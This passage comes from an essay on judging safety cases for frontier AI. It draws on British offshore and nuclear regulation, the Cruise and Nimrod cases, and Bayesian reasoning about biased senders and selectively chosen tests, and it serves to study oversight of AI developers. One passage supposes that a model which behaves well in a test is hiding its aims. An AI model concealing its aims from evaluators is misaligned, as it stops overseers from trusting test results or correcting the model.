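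But Gyges's flat "No" to the question in the essay's title goes too far. The essay appeared in September, before METR published its estimate of a doubled pace and its view that the August report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders could not have learned either from Anthropic's public documents. A check that works by informing people is weaker than one that can halt a release, but it is still useful to regulators, investors and others who can act. However, it lasts only while the company tolerates it. METR's behaviour when the findings were moderately unwelcome does not settle what METR or Anthropic would do if findings threatened Anthropic's business.

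Doubts about evaluators' independence and the science of evaluation are widespread, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) treats both as open questions for the field. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, backed a letter in September setting conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Such conditions bind a company only if it accepts them or a legislature enacts them.

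A government could settle part of the dispute by obtaining the material withheld from the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full, unredacted report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, proposes that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the complete version. An official who read it could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to a competitor, and would not need Anthropic's permission to continue. The public would still have to trust the official, but the official, unlike METR, could have the power to order the company to change course.

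## How a regulator decides on a safety case

An official who can stop a company still needs a way to decide when to do so. Two British regulators have been making such decisions for decades and publish the instructions they give their staff. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses safety cases for nuclear sites, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, assesses them for offshore oil and gas installations.

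### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Gas leaked and ignited, and the explosions and fires killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that every operator should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each of its installations.

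In April 1991 the government transferred responsibility for offshore safety to HSE from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. According to Barrell (1992), who headed HSE's new offshore division, the division gave top priority to Cullen's central recommendations. The regulations took effect in May 1993. Operators submitted all 216 cases for existing installations by the November deadline, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation without an accepted safety case.

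### Choosing what to read

The safety case for an old nuclear plant can run to thousands of documents, so inspectors read a sample. In ONR's *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, Dallas (2022) tells inspectors to work out what an adequate submission should cover and which standards apply before they read much of the company's document, and then to compare the document with that list. Inspectors who begin with the company's text tend to adopt its assumptions and miss its omissions, which are often the most serious faults. Barrett's team drew up their own list of routes to harm for the same reason.

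The inspector then reviews the main claims broadly and spends most of the remaining time where a mistake would matter most, the design is new or the uncertainty is large. Dallas particularly recommends the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks one narrow claim and follows it through every layer of references. For Heron, an inspector might pick the claim that none of the 200 attempts succeeded, and ask for the logs, the software version and the instructions given to the graders. The inspector would then find that the test software crashed in 60 of the attempts, and would check the developer's other tests for the same fault, because a weakness found this way is unlikely to be the only one.

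An inspector who is short of time should take fewer samples but examine each one just as thoroughly. Dallas considers three or four enough for most site inspections, provided the inspector chooses them. Three or four samples can expose a common weakness but may miss a rare one, as may the five that the EU requires for each evaluation. Sampling is therefore a reasonable test of whether a company does careful work, but a poor way to find a single fatal mistake.

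Documents may also describe the plant inaccurately. Wilkinson (2002, in *Safety Cases*), an Australian official who wrote about the British regimes, knew of well-run installations with poor safety cases and poor installations with flattering ones. ONR therefore wants its inspectors to test important claims on site.

### Queries and spoken assurances

HSE and the government's environmental regulator now decide together on offshore safety cases, as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. Its *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out a procedure that starts with an initial review in the first 15 days. If the case has little prospect of acceptance, the regulator returns it at once. Barrett and colleagues wished they could have given Google DeepMind such a quick refusal.

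If the case passes, specialists in different technical subjects each assess their own part and send the company written issues to resolve. One manager combines their findings into a recommendation, a second approves it, and a third person makes the decision. The regulator aims to decide within 180 days for a production platform and 90 for other installations, such as mobile drilling rigs. Two specialists may each assume that the other is covering a problem on the boundary between their subjects, so ONR asks inspectors to agree at the outset who will cover it.

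Company staff often answer an inspector's query by simply saying that all is well. Dallas lets inspectors accept an unsupported assurance sometimes, for instance when the safety case would stand without it, or when it concerns a plain fact that the speaker knows directly. The inspector must record the speaker's name, partly so that the speaker feels responsible for the answer. If the whole case depends on the point, the company has to supply evidence, even if that means repeating the original work and recording it this time.

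Anthropic's February survey would have failed this test. It was the main evidence for the first step of the company's argument, yet METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with five employees. An inspector following ONR's rule would have asked the company to ask the questions again and record the replies.

### When the remaining risk is low enough

An inspector applies Britain's legal test, that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), by asking what more the company could do and why it should not do it. The company can refuse a further measure only if the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

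Inspectors can usually decide on a safety case by comparing the company's precautions with "relevant good practice", meaning measures that regulators have already judged sufficient in similar circumstances. A company may choose a different method if it can show that the method reduces risk as much as the law requires. According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, good practice is only a starting point for a new kind of risk, and the company has to supply a more detailed argument.

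A calculation can help. Suppose a blast wall costs £1 million and would halve the yearly chance of an explosion that kills ten people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, for 20 years. The expected number of deaths prevented is

$$10 \times \left(\frac{1}{1{,}000} - \frac{1}{2{,}000}\right) \times 20 = 0.1$$

If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the wall has a benefit of £200,000 and costs five times as much. The law does not specify when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. ONR cites John Locke, a former head of HSE, who suggested a limit of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, about two times for low risks to the public and about ten times for higher risks to the public. By these figures, the company could leave out the wall if it protected only workers, but would have to build it if it protected members of the public who faced a high risk.

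ONR does not decide on the basis of such a calculation alone. Wilkinson describes an offshore platform where the main gas pipeline ran past the living quarters. The operator's risk figures suggested that no changes were necessary, but good engineering practice pointed to several. The operator eventually strengthened the blast walls and pipe supports and fitted a system that releases the gas automatically. Wilkinson warns that companies have sometimes relied on such figures more than the failure data justify. For example, there may be plenty of failure records for ordinary valves, but it is unclear how well they apply to the very large, individually made valves on offshore platforms. AI developers are tempted to do the same when they use benchmark scores to predict a system's behaviour in a new setting.

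Under the British test, a company can do everything reasonably practicable and still leave a risk that ONR considers unacceptable, so "we have taken every reasonable precaution" is not a complete defence. ONR also believes it has no authority to weigh national benefits such as "keeping the lights on". An AI regulator under the same rule would have to disregard Anthropic's argument that its work benefits society overall, and leave that judgement to elected politicians.

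### What acceptance means

HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* instructs inspectors on a version of the rules that later regulations have largely replaced. It states that acceptance means that, in HSE's professional judgement, the document contains the required facts and a reasoned case. Acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". The operator must "demonstrate" certain things, which HSE takes to mean "show" rather than "prove". A demonstration is deficient if, for example, the operator's search for hazards was too weak to support its decisions, or if further precautions are reasonably practicable.

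HSE can accept a case that reveals a breach of safety law if the case includes a plan to correct the breach. This works like a conditional acceptance, because the operator must by law follow the procedures and arrangements in its accepted case. HSE can later order revisions. If it rejects the revisions, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating. The operator must also review the case at least every five years.

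HSE says that accepting a safety case involves no verification. Inspectors rely on what the operator wrote, so they treat a deliberately misleading case as a serious offence. Wilkinson, however, says that inspectors sometimes check an installation, especially a new one, before accepting its case, and otherwise check it afterwards.

ONR grades each formal submission by colour:

| Rating | What the inspector found | What ONR does about permission |
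|---|---|---|
| Green | The company generally meets good practice, with minor faults at most | Recommends granting it |
| Amber | A significant shortfall, or a significant or systematic failure in the quality of the case | Considers withholding it |
| Red | Major inadequacies or breaches of necessary standards | Withholds it, and may order a running plant to shut down |

The grade applies to the first version the company formally submitted. If an inspector's objections lead to a much better second version, ONR may grant permission but still records the poor grade and looks into why the company's own checks failed. METR followed similar reasoning when it advised readers to use its review of Anthropic's original text rather than the version that allowed for corrections.

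Outright refusals were rare in the early offshore regime. By the end of March 1995, HSE had accepted 89 safety cases and no dispute had gone to its governing body for review. One rig owner withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain after HSE objected that the owner had not shown the risks to be tolerable. A count of refusals would miss that withdrawal. It would also miss every change that operators made during the assessment, which is why Wilkinson thinks the public underestimates how much enforcement there is.

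### Whether safety cases reduced accidents

HSE's 1995 evaluation contains the most detailed early figures. In 13 safety cases with enough data, the operators' risk estimates implied four deaths a year before planned improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that fall. These figures are predictions, and they assume that the operators carry out all the planned work. HSE chose the 13 cases because they had enough data, so they may not represent the other installations.

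According to the evaluation, HSE had sent operators 588 notes about matters that would or might prevent acceptance. In a small sample of cases, about 10% of notes led to changes in equipment or management, 45% led the operator to clarify its argument, and 45% led it to supply more information. HSE argued that the prospect of scrutiny may have improved safety at least as much as the notes did, because operators fixed problems before submitting. This is plausible, though nobody has measured the size of the effect. Wilkinson describes one operator that spent about £6 million on pipework after noticing a danger while preparing its case.

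The effect of the regulations is hard to separate from that of the other changes that followed Piper Alpha. Of 21 companies in an independent survey, nine said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report. Since Cullen had proposed the regulations, some companies were probably preparing for them before they took effect. Others had commercial reasons to improve, and the government had separately required new emergency valves on pipelines. Compliance with the safety case rules cost the industry about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, roughly half of its total spending in response to Cullen.

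Wilkinson reports that a follow-up study in 1999 confirmed the positive conclusion of the 1995 evaluation. In the 2006 foreword to HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, the head of the offshore division wrote that incidents had fallen and that he believed the regulations had played a significant part. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Neither he nor the 1995 evaluators could compare the North Sea with an otherwise identical industry that had no safety cases.

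Disasters are too rare to show quickly whether the regulations worked. Suppose one on the scale of Piper Alpha had happened every 20 years on average. Even if the regulations achieved nothing, there would be a 61% chance of ten years without another. Ruling out the old rate with 95% confidence would take about 60 years without a disaster, by the 3/*n* rule. The evidence supports the view that safety cases made companies find and fix hazards, but it only weakly supports any particular estimate of how many lives they saved.

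### Driverless cars and Cruise

Regulators of driverless cars already receive safety arguments about an AI system. UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American body UL first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case for such a vehicle must address, from unusual road users to maintenance. It also requires an independent assessment and continued monitoring once the vehicles are in use. It does not prescribe a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate, so an assessor can find that a case meets the standard without deciding that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular city.

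In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV long relied on test summaries and the company's own certification that its vehicles were safe. In April 2025 it proposed rules that would also require a safety case.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it can legally drive itself. The government must set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold information it has a duty to provide. The government planned to open the full scheme in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services earlier.

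Regulators depend heavily on companies' candour, as California learned from its dealings with Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV said it saw video only up to the first stop and learned of the dragging from another agency, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording.

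The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, eleven days after it received the full video. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, had played it over an internet connection that sometimes failed, and had not mentioned the dragging. They did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

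The DMV could suspend Cruise's permit without proving that its cars were more dangerous than human drivers. A company that misleads its regulator makes all its other evidence less reliable. The DMV was also lucky that a second agency had seen the recording. With a general-purpose AI system, the only record would often be in the developer's own logs.

### What general-purpose AI lacks

Four conditions make these decisions easier in the older industries, and driverless cars meet more of them than general-purpose AI does.

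| Condition | Offshore and nuclear | Driverless cars | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled list of hazards | Largely, though each site differs | Partly: collisions are familiar, but rare road situations are hard to list | No: new abilities and uses create new routes to harm |
| Accident data | Long records for common equipment, little for disasters | Many miles of driving to compare with human drivers, but few deaths | Records of misuse and incidents, but no series of catastrophes |
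| Power to refuse | Before operation starts | Before deployment in California and Britain | After release in the EU; none in the American state laws |
| Trained assessors | Specialists with written procedures | A small but growing group | A few government institutes, nonprofits and companies |

The shortage of accident data especially undermines the ALARP test. Suppose a filter for Heron costs $5 million a year and would halve the chance of a cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage. If that chance is 1 in 100 a year, the filter prevents $5 million of expected damage a year, and Heron's developer should clearly install it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the filter prevents only $50,000 of expected damage and costs 100 times its benefit. Experts could reasonably disagree that much about the chance, and there is no relevant good practice yet to settle whether the developer should install the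 filter.

Legislators could grant the power to refuse fairly quickly, and regulators could hire and train assessors within a few years. The list of hazards and the accident data will take longer, and nobody should want data on catastrophes, since only catastrophes would produce it. But several of the older regulators' practices need neither. An AI regulator could start now to write down its expectations before reading a submission, trace one claim to its raw data, record who gave each assurance, and grade the first version it receives.

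### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose a reviewer has read the weaker tests of Heron, which used poor elicitation, and thinks there is an 82% chance that Heron cannot help an unskilled attacker. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that Heron is safe, the regulator refuses permission, but if the regulator must show with 95% confidence that Heron is dangerous, the developer may release it. The two rules lead to opposite decisions whenever the probability of danger is between 5% and 95%, which covers most of the hard cases.

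The two rules also give developers different incentives. Better elicitation would have raised the reviewer's confidence to about 96%, enough to release Heron under the stricter rule. A developer that has to show its model is safe therefore has a reason to test hard, while one that may release its model until someone else shows it is dangerous gains nothing from a harder test and risks producing that evidence itself.

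The right level of proof depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *H* the cost of releasing a dangerous one and *D* the cost of holding back a safe one. Refusal is the better choice when

$$pH > (1-p)D \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{D}{D+H}$$

If releasing a dangerous system is 19 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the regulator should refuse release whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5%. Requiring a 95% probability of danger before refusing makes sense only if delaying a safe system is 19 times as bad as releasing a dangerous one. That is hard to believe for a model that could contribute to mass deaths, but quite possible for a minor update that fixes security flaws.

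A strict burden on developers has a serious drawback, because a regulator that demanded a full and correct safety case would in effect ban new frontier models. No developer can yet produce such a case. Some people who fear human extinction from AI want that ban. Others object that it would also hold back useful systems and leave frontier development to developers in other countries.

The British offshore rules are a compromise, because they put the burden on the operator but require a reasoned case rather than proof of safety beyond doubt. A regulator could also vary the standard with the decision, asking for a stronger case before a developer publishes a model's weights than before a limited release on the developer's own servers.

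The burden of proof also determines what happens when the regulator is slow. An offshore operator cannot start production until the regulator has reviewed its safety case, so it has a reason to want a well-staffed regulator. Under the EU's rules, an AI developer can release its model once it has submitted its report, even if the regulator has not read it.

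## Recipients who have already made up their minds

A regulator can read every submission and still make the decision it would have made without them. Suppose three officials read the report on Heron's 200 failed attempts, and none becomes noticeably more confident that Heron is safe. The first was already almost certain that it is dangerous. The second thinks the developer would have reported a clean result whatever the tests showed. The third finds faults in the method that she would have overlooked if Heron had succeeded.

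Recipients can reasonably be nearly certain or distrustful, depending on their reasons. Judging a test by whether they like its result is a mistake, but a common one that is hard to notice in oneself.

### Near-certainty

A recipient who is 99.9% sure that a system is safe holds odds of 999 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, a finding that is ten times as likely if the system is unsafe as if it is safe reduces those odds to 99.9 to 1, or 99.0% confidence. To lower the recipient's confidence to about 50%, the finding would have to be a thousand times as likely if the system is unsafe.

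| Initial confidence that the system is safe | After a finding 10 times likelier if it is unsafe | After a finding 1,000 times likelier if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 50% |
| 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same figures apply to a recipient who is sure of danger and reads a reassuring result. Someone who starts with a probability of exactly 0 or 1 never updates it, because multiplying zero or infinite odds by any finite ratio changes nothing. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid those two values Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

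If a finding lowers an official's confidence that a system is safe from 99.9% to 99.0%, the probability of danger has risen tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If releasing a dangerous system is 199 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a regulator should refuse release once the probability of danger passes 0.5%. The finding should therefore reverse the decision, even though the official still thinks the system is almost certainly safe. For severe harms, recipients should ask whether the evidence has moved the probability of danger past the threshold for acting, and give less weight to whether it has changed their general opinion.

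Some recipients are justified in being 99.9% confident that a system is safe. An official reviewing a small security fix to a model that millions of people have used for a year may well be one of them. A new frontier model has no such record to support that confidence. Certainty that it is dangerous is no easier to justify, because there has been no series of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often such systems cause one.

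People also tend to be surer than they should be. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1977, people who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that they had answered a general-knowledge question correctly were right only about 80% to 90% of the time. Officials may do better when judging their own subject. But if a recipient is 99.9% sure that a system is safe when she should be only 85% sure, a finding ten times more likely if the system is dangerous should lower her confidence to about 36%, rather than the 99.0% she would reach by starting from 99.9%.

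There is a way to catch a belief that has stopped responding to evidence at all. Someone certain of danger may hold that a model which misbehaves in a test is dangerous, and that one which behaves well is hiding its aims. Someone certain of safety may take good behaviour as confirmation and dismiss bad behaviour as the product of a contrived test. Both positions break a rule of probability. For a claim *C* and a possible result *E*:

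$$P(C) = P(E)\,P(C \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(C \mid \text{not } E)$$

A person's current confidence that a model is dangerous must equal the average of what it would be after each possible test result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. If misbehaviour would make her more worried, good behaviour must make her less worried, though perhaps only a little. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a model is dangerous. She also thinks a dangerous model would behave well in the test 95% of the time and a safe one always would. Good behaviour then lowers her estimate to about 59%. She can reasonably say that a pass barely matters, but she can't count it as a sign of danger.

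### Distrust of the sender

A recipient with an open mind can read a report carefully, understand all of it, and still be right to barely change her view if the developer has a reason to reassure her. If the developer would always report "safe" when that is true, and would also report it 90% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio of the report is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. A recipient who starts out 50% confident that the system is safe should then end at about 53%.

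An auditor can change this without new evidence about the model. If the auditor checks the logs and methods, so that a false "safe" gets through only 20% of the time, the ratio rises to 5 and the recipient ends up about 83% confident that the model is safe. Doubts about the auditor's independence reduce this gain. If there is a 30% chance that the auditor is too friendly to catch anything, a false "safe" gets through 41% of the time, and the recipient's confidence ends up at about 71%.

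Even a biased developer's report of "safe" is weak evidence of safety, so a recipient who becomes less confident after reading one needs some further reason, such as signs of fabrication. A biased developer's bad news deserves far more weight than its good news. In the example, the developer never reports "unsafe" about a safe system, so one such report shows that the system is unsafe. Real companies are less extreme, but Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research is still more informative than its earlier statement that it had not, even though a company selling shares is under legal pressure to disclose its risks.

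The 90% is a factual estimate, and a recipient should be able to defend it with evidence such as how often the developer has published results against its own interest, whether its past statements held up, and what penalty it would face for a false one. After the Cruise affair, California's officials had good grounds for a high figure. A recipient who assigns 100% to every developer without looking at their records has still made up her mind in advance, but about the developers instead of their systems. The same arithmetic applies to a campaign group or an evaluator that would call a model dangerous whatever it found.

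### Silence, and the choice of test

Economists have studied how much a recipient can learn from a sender who wants a particular decision. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a hopeful answer for cases where the sender can withhold information but can't falsify it.

Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally common, and may publish it or stay silent. If they all stayed silent, a regulator would assume each had the average score, 50. Any developer with a higher score would then gain by publishing. The developers who remained silent would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and this would continue until only those with the lowest scores stayed silent. A regulator that treats silence as a sign of a low score therefore gets nearly all the information without having to demand it.

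This works only if publishing the score doesn't harm the developer and the regulator knows that the developer has one. AI developers often have a respectable excuse for silence, since a result may contain trade secrets or help an attacker, and a company may never have run the test. Ronald Dye analysed the excuse of having no result in 1985. If half of the developers in the example have no score and the regulator can't tell which ones, the regulator should expect silent developers to average about 41, so any developer with a lower score looks better by staying silent. A law that requires a particular test removes this excuse, because everyone then knows that the result exists. Having an outsider judge whether each redaction is justified stops developers from using secrecy as an excuse to hide low scores.

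In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow considered a sender who reports every result honestly but chooses what to investigate. Their example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge, but the same numbers can be applied to a regulator. Suppose 30 of every 100 systems are safe, and the regulator approves any system that is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, it would approve none. The developers then design a test that all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. A system that passes is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves 60 systems, half of them unsafe.

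Nobody has lied, and the regulator knows exactly how the test works. Yet by its own standard the regulator gains nothing, because at 50% confidence it is indifferent between approving a system and refusing it. The developers' test passes as many unsafe systems as that standard allows, and a stricter standard would allow fewer. If the regulator required 95% confidence, at most one or two unsafe systems could pass with the 30 safe ones.

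Letting Heron work alone could be a test of this kind, even if the developer ran all 200 attempts and published every log. Having an auditor confirm the logs would not help, because the fault is in the choice of test. The regulator has to choose some of the tests itself, or at least ask what a dangerous system would have to do to fail the developer's tests.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and entered a compartment containing a pipe that carried very hot air. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no system to put it out.

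RAF Nimrod XV230 had a safety case, finished in 2005, the year before it crashed. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. His summary of the findings, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk, and that the 14 deaths were avoidable.

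BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had carried out the first two phases of the work, a project team at the Ministry of Defence had carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. BAE handed over its part in 2004 with 40% of the hazards still "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of them was Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how much work it had left undone, and gave QinetiQ and the ministry's team the impression that they could approve it. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports, and the ministry's team approved it without reading them carefully. The team later rated H73 as "Tolerable". BAE responded to the Review by saying that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ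 Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which teaches military staff how to avoid a repeat, lists several statements in the document that anyone familiar with the aircraft could have corrected.

| Subject | In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the compartment | Detection and suppression systems | Neither |
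| Use of the hot pipe | Only while starting the engines | Routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation of the pipe | Keeps the surface cooler | Gaps, bare sections and poor condition |
| Leaks from a fuel coupling | One in a million flying hours | About 30 a year across the fleet in 1988 |

The false entry about fire protection was more harmful than a blank one would have been, because it gave readers a reason to stop worrying about fire. Few people at the Nimrods' home base, RAF Kinloss, even knew that the safety case existed. It would also have been hard for them to consult, because the full version was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

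Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were documenting something they already knew. Thirty years of flying would have justified a fairly strong prior, but the record was less reassuring than they supposed. The Royal Air Force had already lost other Nimrods, and the crew of one had ditched it after a fire they couldn't put out. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Much of the safe flying also came before the refuelling modification and the heavy use of ageing aircraft over Afghanistan and Iraq, so it partly reflected different conditions.

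A strong prior can justify giving a hazard report little weight, but not approving it without reading it. The people who approved the Nimrod safety case acted as if they were exactly 100% confident, since with any less confidence they would have had some reason to read it. They also trusted the sender, BAE, too much. QinetiQ's job was to reduce the chance that a false claim of safety would be accepted. By signing without reading, it left that chance unchanged and made BAE's claim look better supported.

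Haddon-Cave wrote knowing the outcome, and hindsight makes an overlooked warning look more obvious than it was. H73, for example, was one hazard among many. But people could see at the time that 40% of the hazards were still open.

Nine releases without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the tenth model in a series is safe, though anyone reviewing it will be tempted to conclude that it is "safe anyway". Even if all nine had been equally risky, their record could not rule out, with 95% confidence, a catastrophe risk of up to 28% per release. The tenth model is also likely to be more capable than the earlier ones, and people will probably use it for more.

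### How people read unwelcome evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and accept evidence that favours what one already believes. In the best-known experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Students on both sides judged the study that agreed with them to be better conducted. After reading both, they reported holding their original views more strongly.

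The finding that people rate studies they agree with more highly has held up better than the finding that their views harden. When Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment, participants again rated the study that supported their view more highly and said that their views had hardened. But a comparison of their attitudes before and after did not show that they had. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, one of them based on the death-penalty design, and found that people on both sides generally moved a little in the direction of the evidence they read.

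A related claim, that correcting a false political belief can strengthen it, has less support. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a "backfire effect" in 2010 among conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found that none backfired. A developer or critic can therefore expect hostile recipients to change their minds less than the evidence warrants, but has little reason to fear strengthening their existing views.

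People can judge the same study differently without being biased. When physicists reported in 2011 that particles had travelled faster than light, their colleagues were right to suspect the equipment, which turned out to have a loose cable. But a reader can easily count her prior belief twice if she discounts a study because its result surprises her and then weighs the discounted study against that same belief.

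Reviewers of technical documents have shown a bias that this argument doesn't justify. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of an invented paper. The versions had identical methods and the same five planted errors, but one reported that a treatment worked better and the other reported no difference. Among the 210 reviewers who replied, 97% of those who saw the positive version recommended publishing it, compared with 80% of those who saw the other. Reviewers of the positive version also caught fewer errors, an average of 0.41 each compared with 0.85. The paper's conclusion had no bearing on whether these were errors, so those reviewers had checked less carefully. The gap in recommendations was large at one journal and inconclusive at the other, and the experiment measured a preference for positive results in general, which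 is not quite the same as a prior belief.

Other people's conclusions can also sway experts. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case years earlier, and said it was a pair the FBI had notoriously matched in error. Three now called it a non-match, one could not decide, and one kept to the original finding. The sample was tiny, and the hint was very strong. Lisa Hall and Emma Player (2008) tested 70 examiners with a milder context, the seriousness of the crime, and found no significant effect on their conclusions.

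There is much less research on people who review safety arguments. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), a mailing-list debate among safety engineers, Andrew Rae of the University of York suggested experiments to test which errors reviewers catch and miss, whether writing out an argument helps them find its weaknesses, and how they perform after being led to believe that a system is probably safe. Emerson's design would suit the last question well. A regulator could plant the same errors in two versions of a safety case that reach different conclusions, and count how many its inspectors find in each.

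### Leveson's criticism and the replies

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many people proposed that American drilling should adopt safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who advised the American commission on the spill, examined the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and has argued against it since. Her main objection is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is, and that reviewers share this bias. She considers this risk worse than that of prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator sets detailed requirements based on past accidents.

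She has practical objections too. A regulator can't be an expert in every kind of argument a company might make. She once spoke to a European official whose agency accepted companies' probability calculations because their systems were too complex for its staff to understand. When she asked how the staff could know that the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer. Safety cases also need many skilled people. By her figures, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

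Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore regime while at HSE, accepts in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the point about bias is important, but argues that it is exactly why Britain and Australia make the regulator challenge each case so rigorously. He also objects that Leveson gave no source for a claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases, and that she relied too heavily on Nimrod, a badly flawed example. He was defending a system he had helped build, but he is right that the accident-rate claim needed a source. His main reply is less complete, because Leveson argues that the challengers are biased too. Inspectors need a method that protects them from this bias, and a rule to challenge rigorously doesn't supply one.

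Peter Ladkin, who taught logic for decades and works with professional assessors, gives a different reply in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014). He points out that assessors face much the same documents and people whether or not anyone calls the result a safety case, and that some companies present identical arguments under both kinds of regulation. Any bias should therefore appear equally in both. In an earlier message, he cited research that he said had found no role for confirmation bias in people's ability to detect logical fallacies.

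That finding would not have helped the Nimrod's crew much, because the errors in the aircraft's safety case were mostly false statements and missing hazards. An assessor who is excellent at spotting fallacies can still miss both. Ladkin's comparison also overlooks one advantage of prescriptive rules, that the regulator chooses the questions. A company that wants to avoid discussing fire suppression can more easily leave it out of an argument it designs itself than out of a form with a question about it.

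A prescribed list based on past accidents leaves out new kinds of accident. This would be a serious weakness for AI, because there have been few accidents to draw on. An AI regulator can still require developers to answer a fixed set of questions as well as present an argument in a form they choose.

Critics and defenders of safety cases agree more than their exchanges suggest. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins favour safety cases and reject some of the usual objections, such as that companies only write them at the end of development, but they regard the risk of confirmation bias as credible. Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" but still wanted to keep the method. He told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that safety cases are "invaluable" when people use them properly. He had earlier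 recommended calling them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the risks to manage instead of assuming safety. Nobody seems to have tested whether the new name changes how people write them.

### Ways to read more fairly

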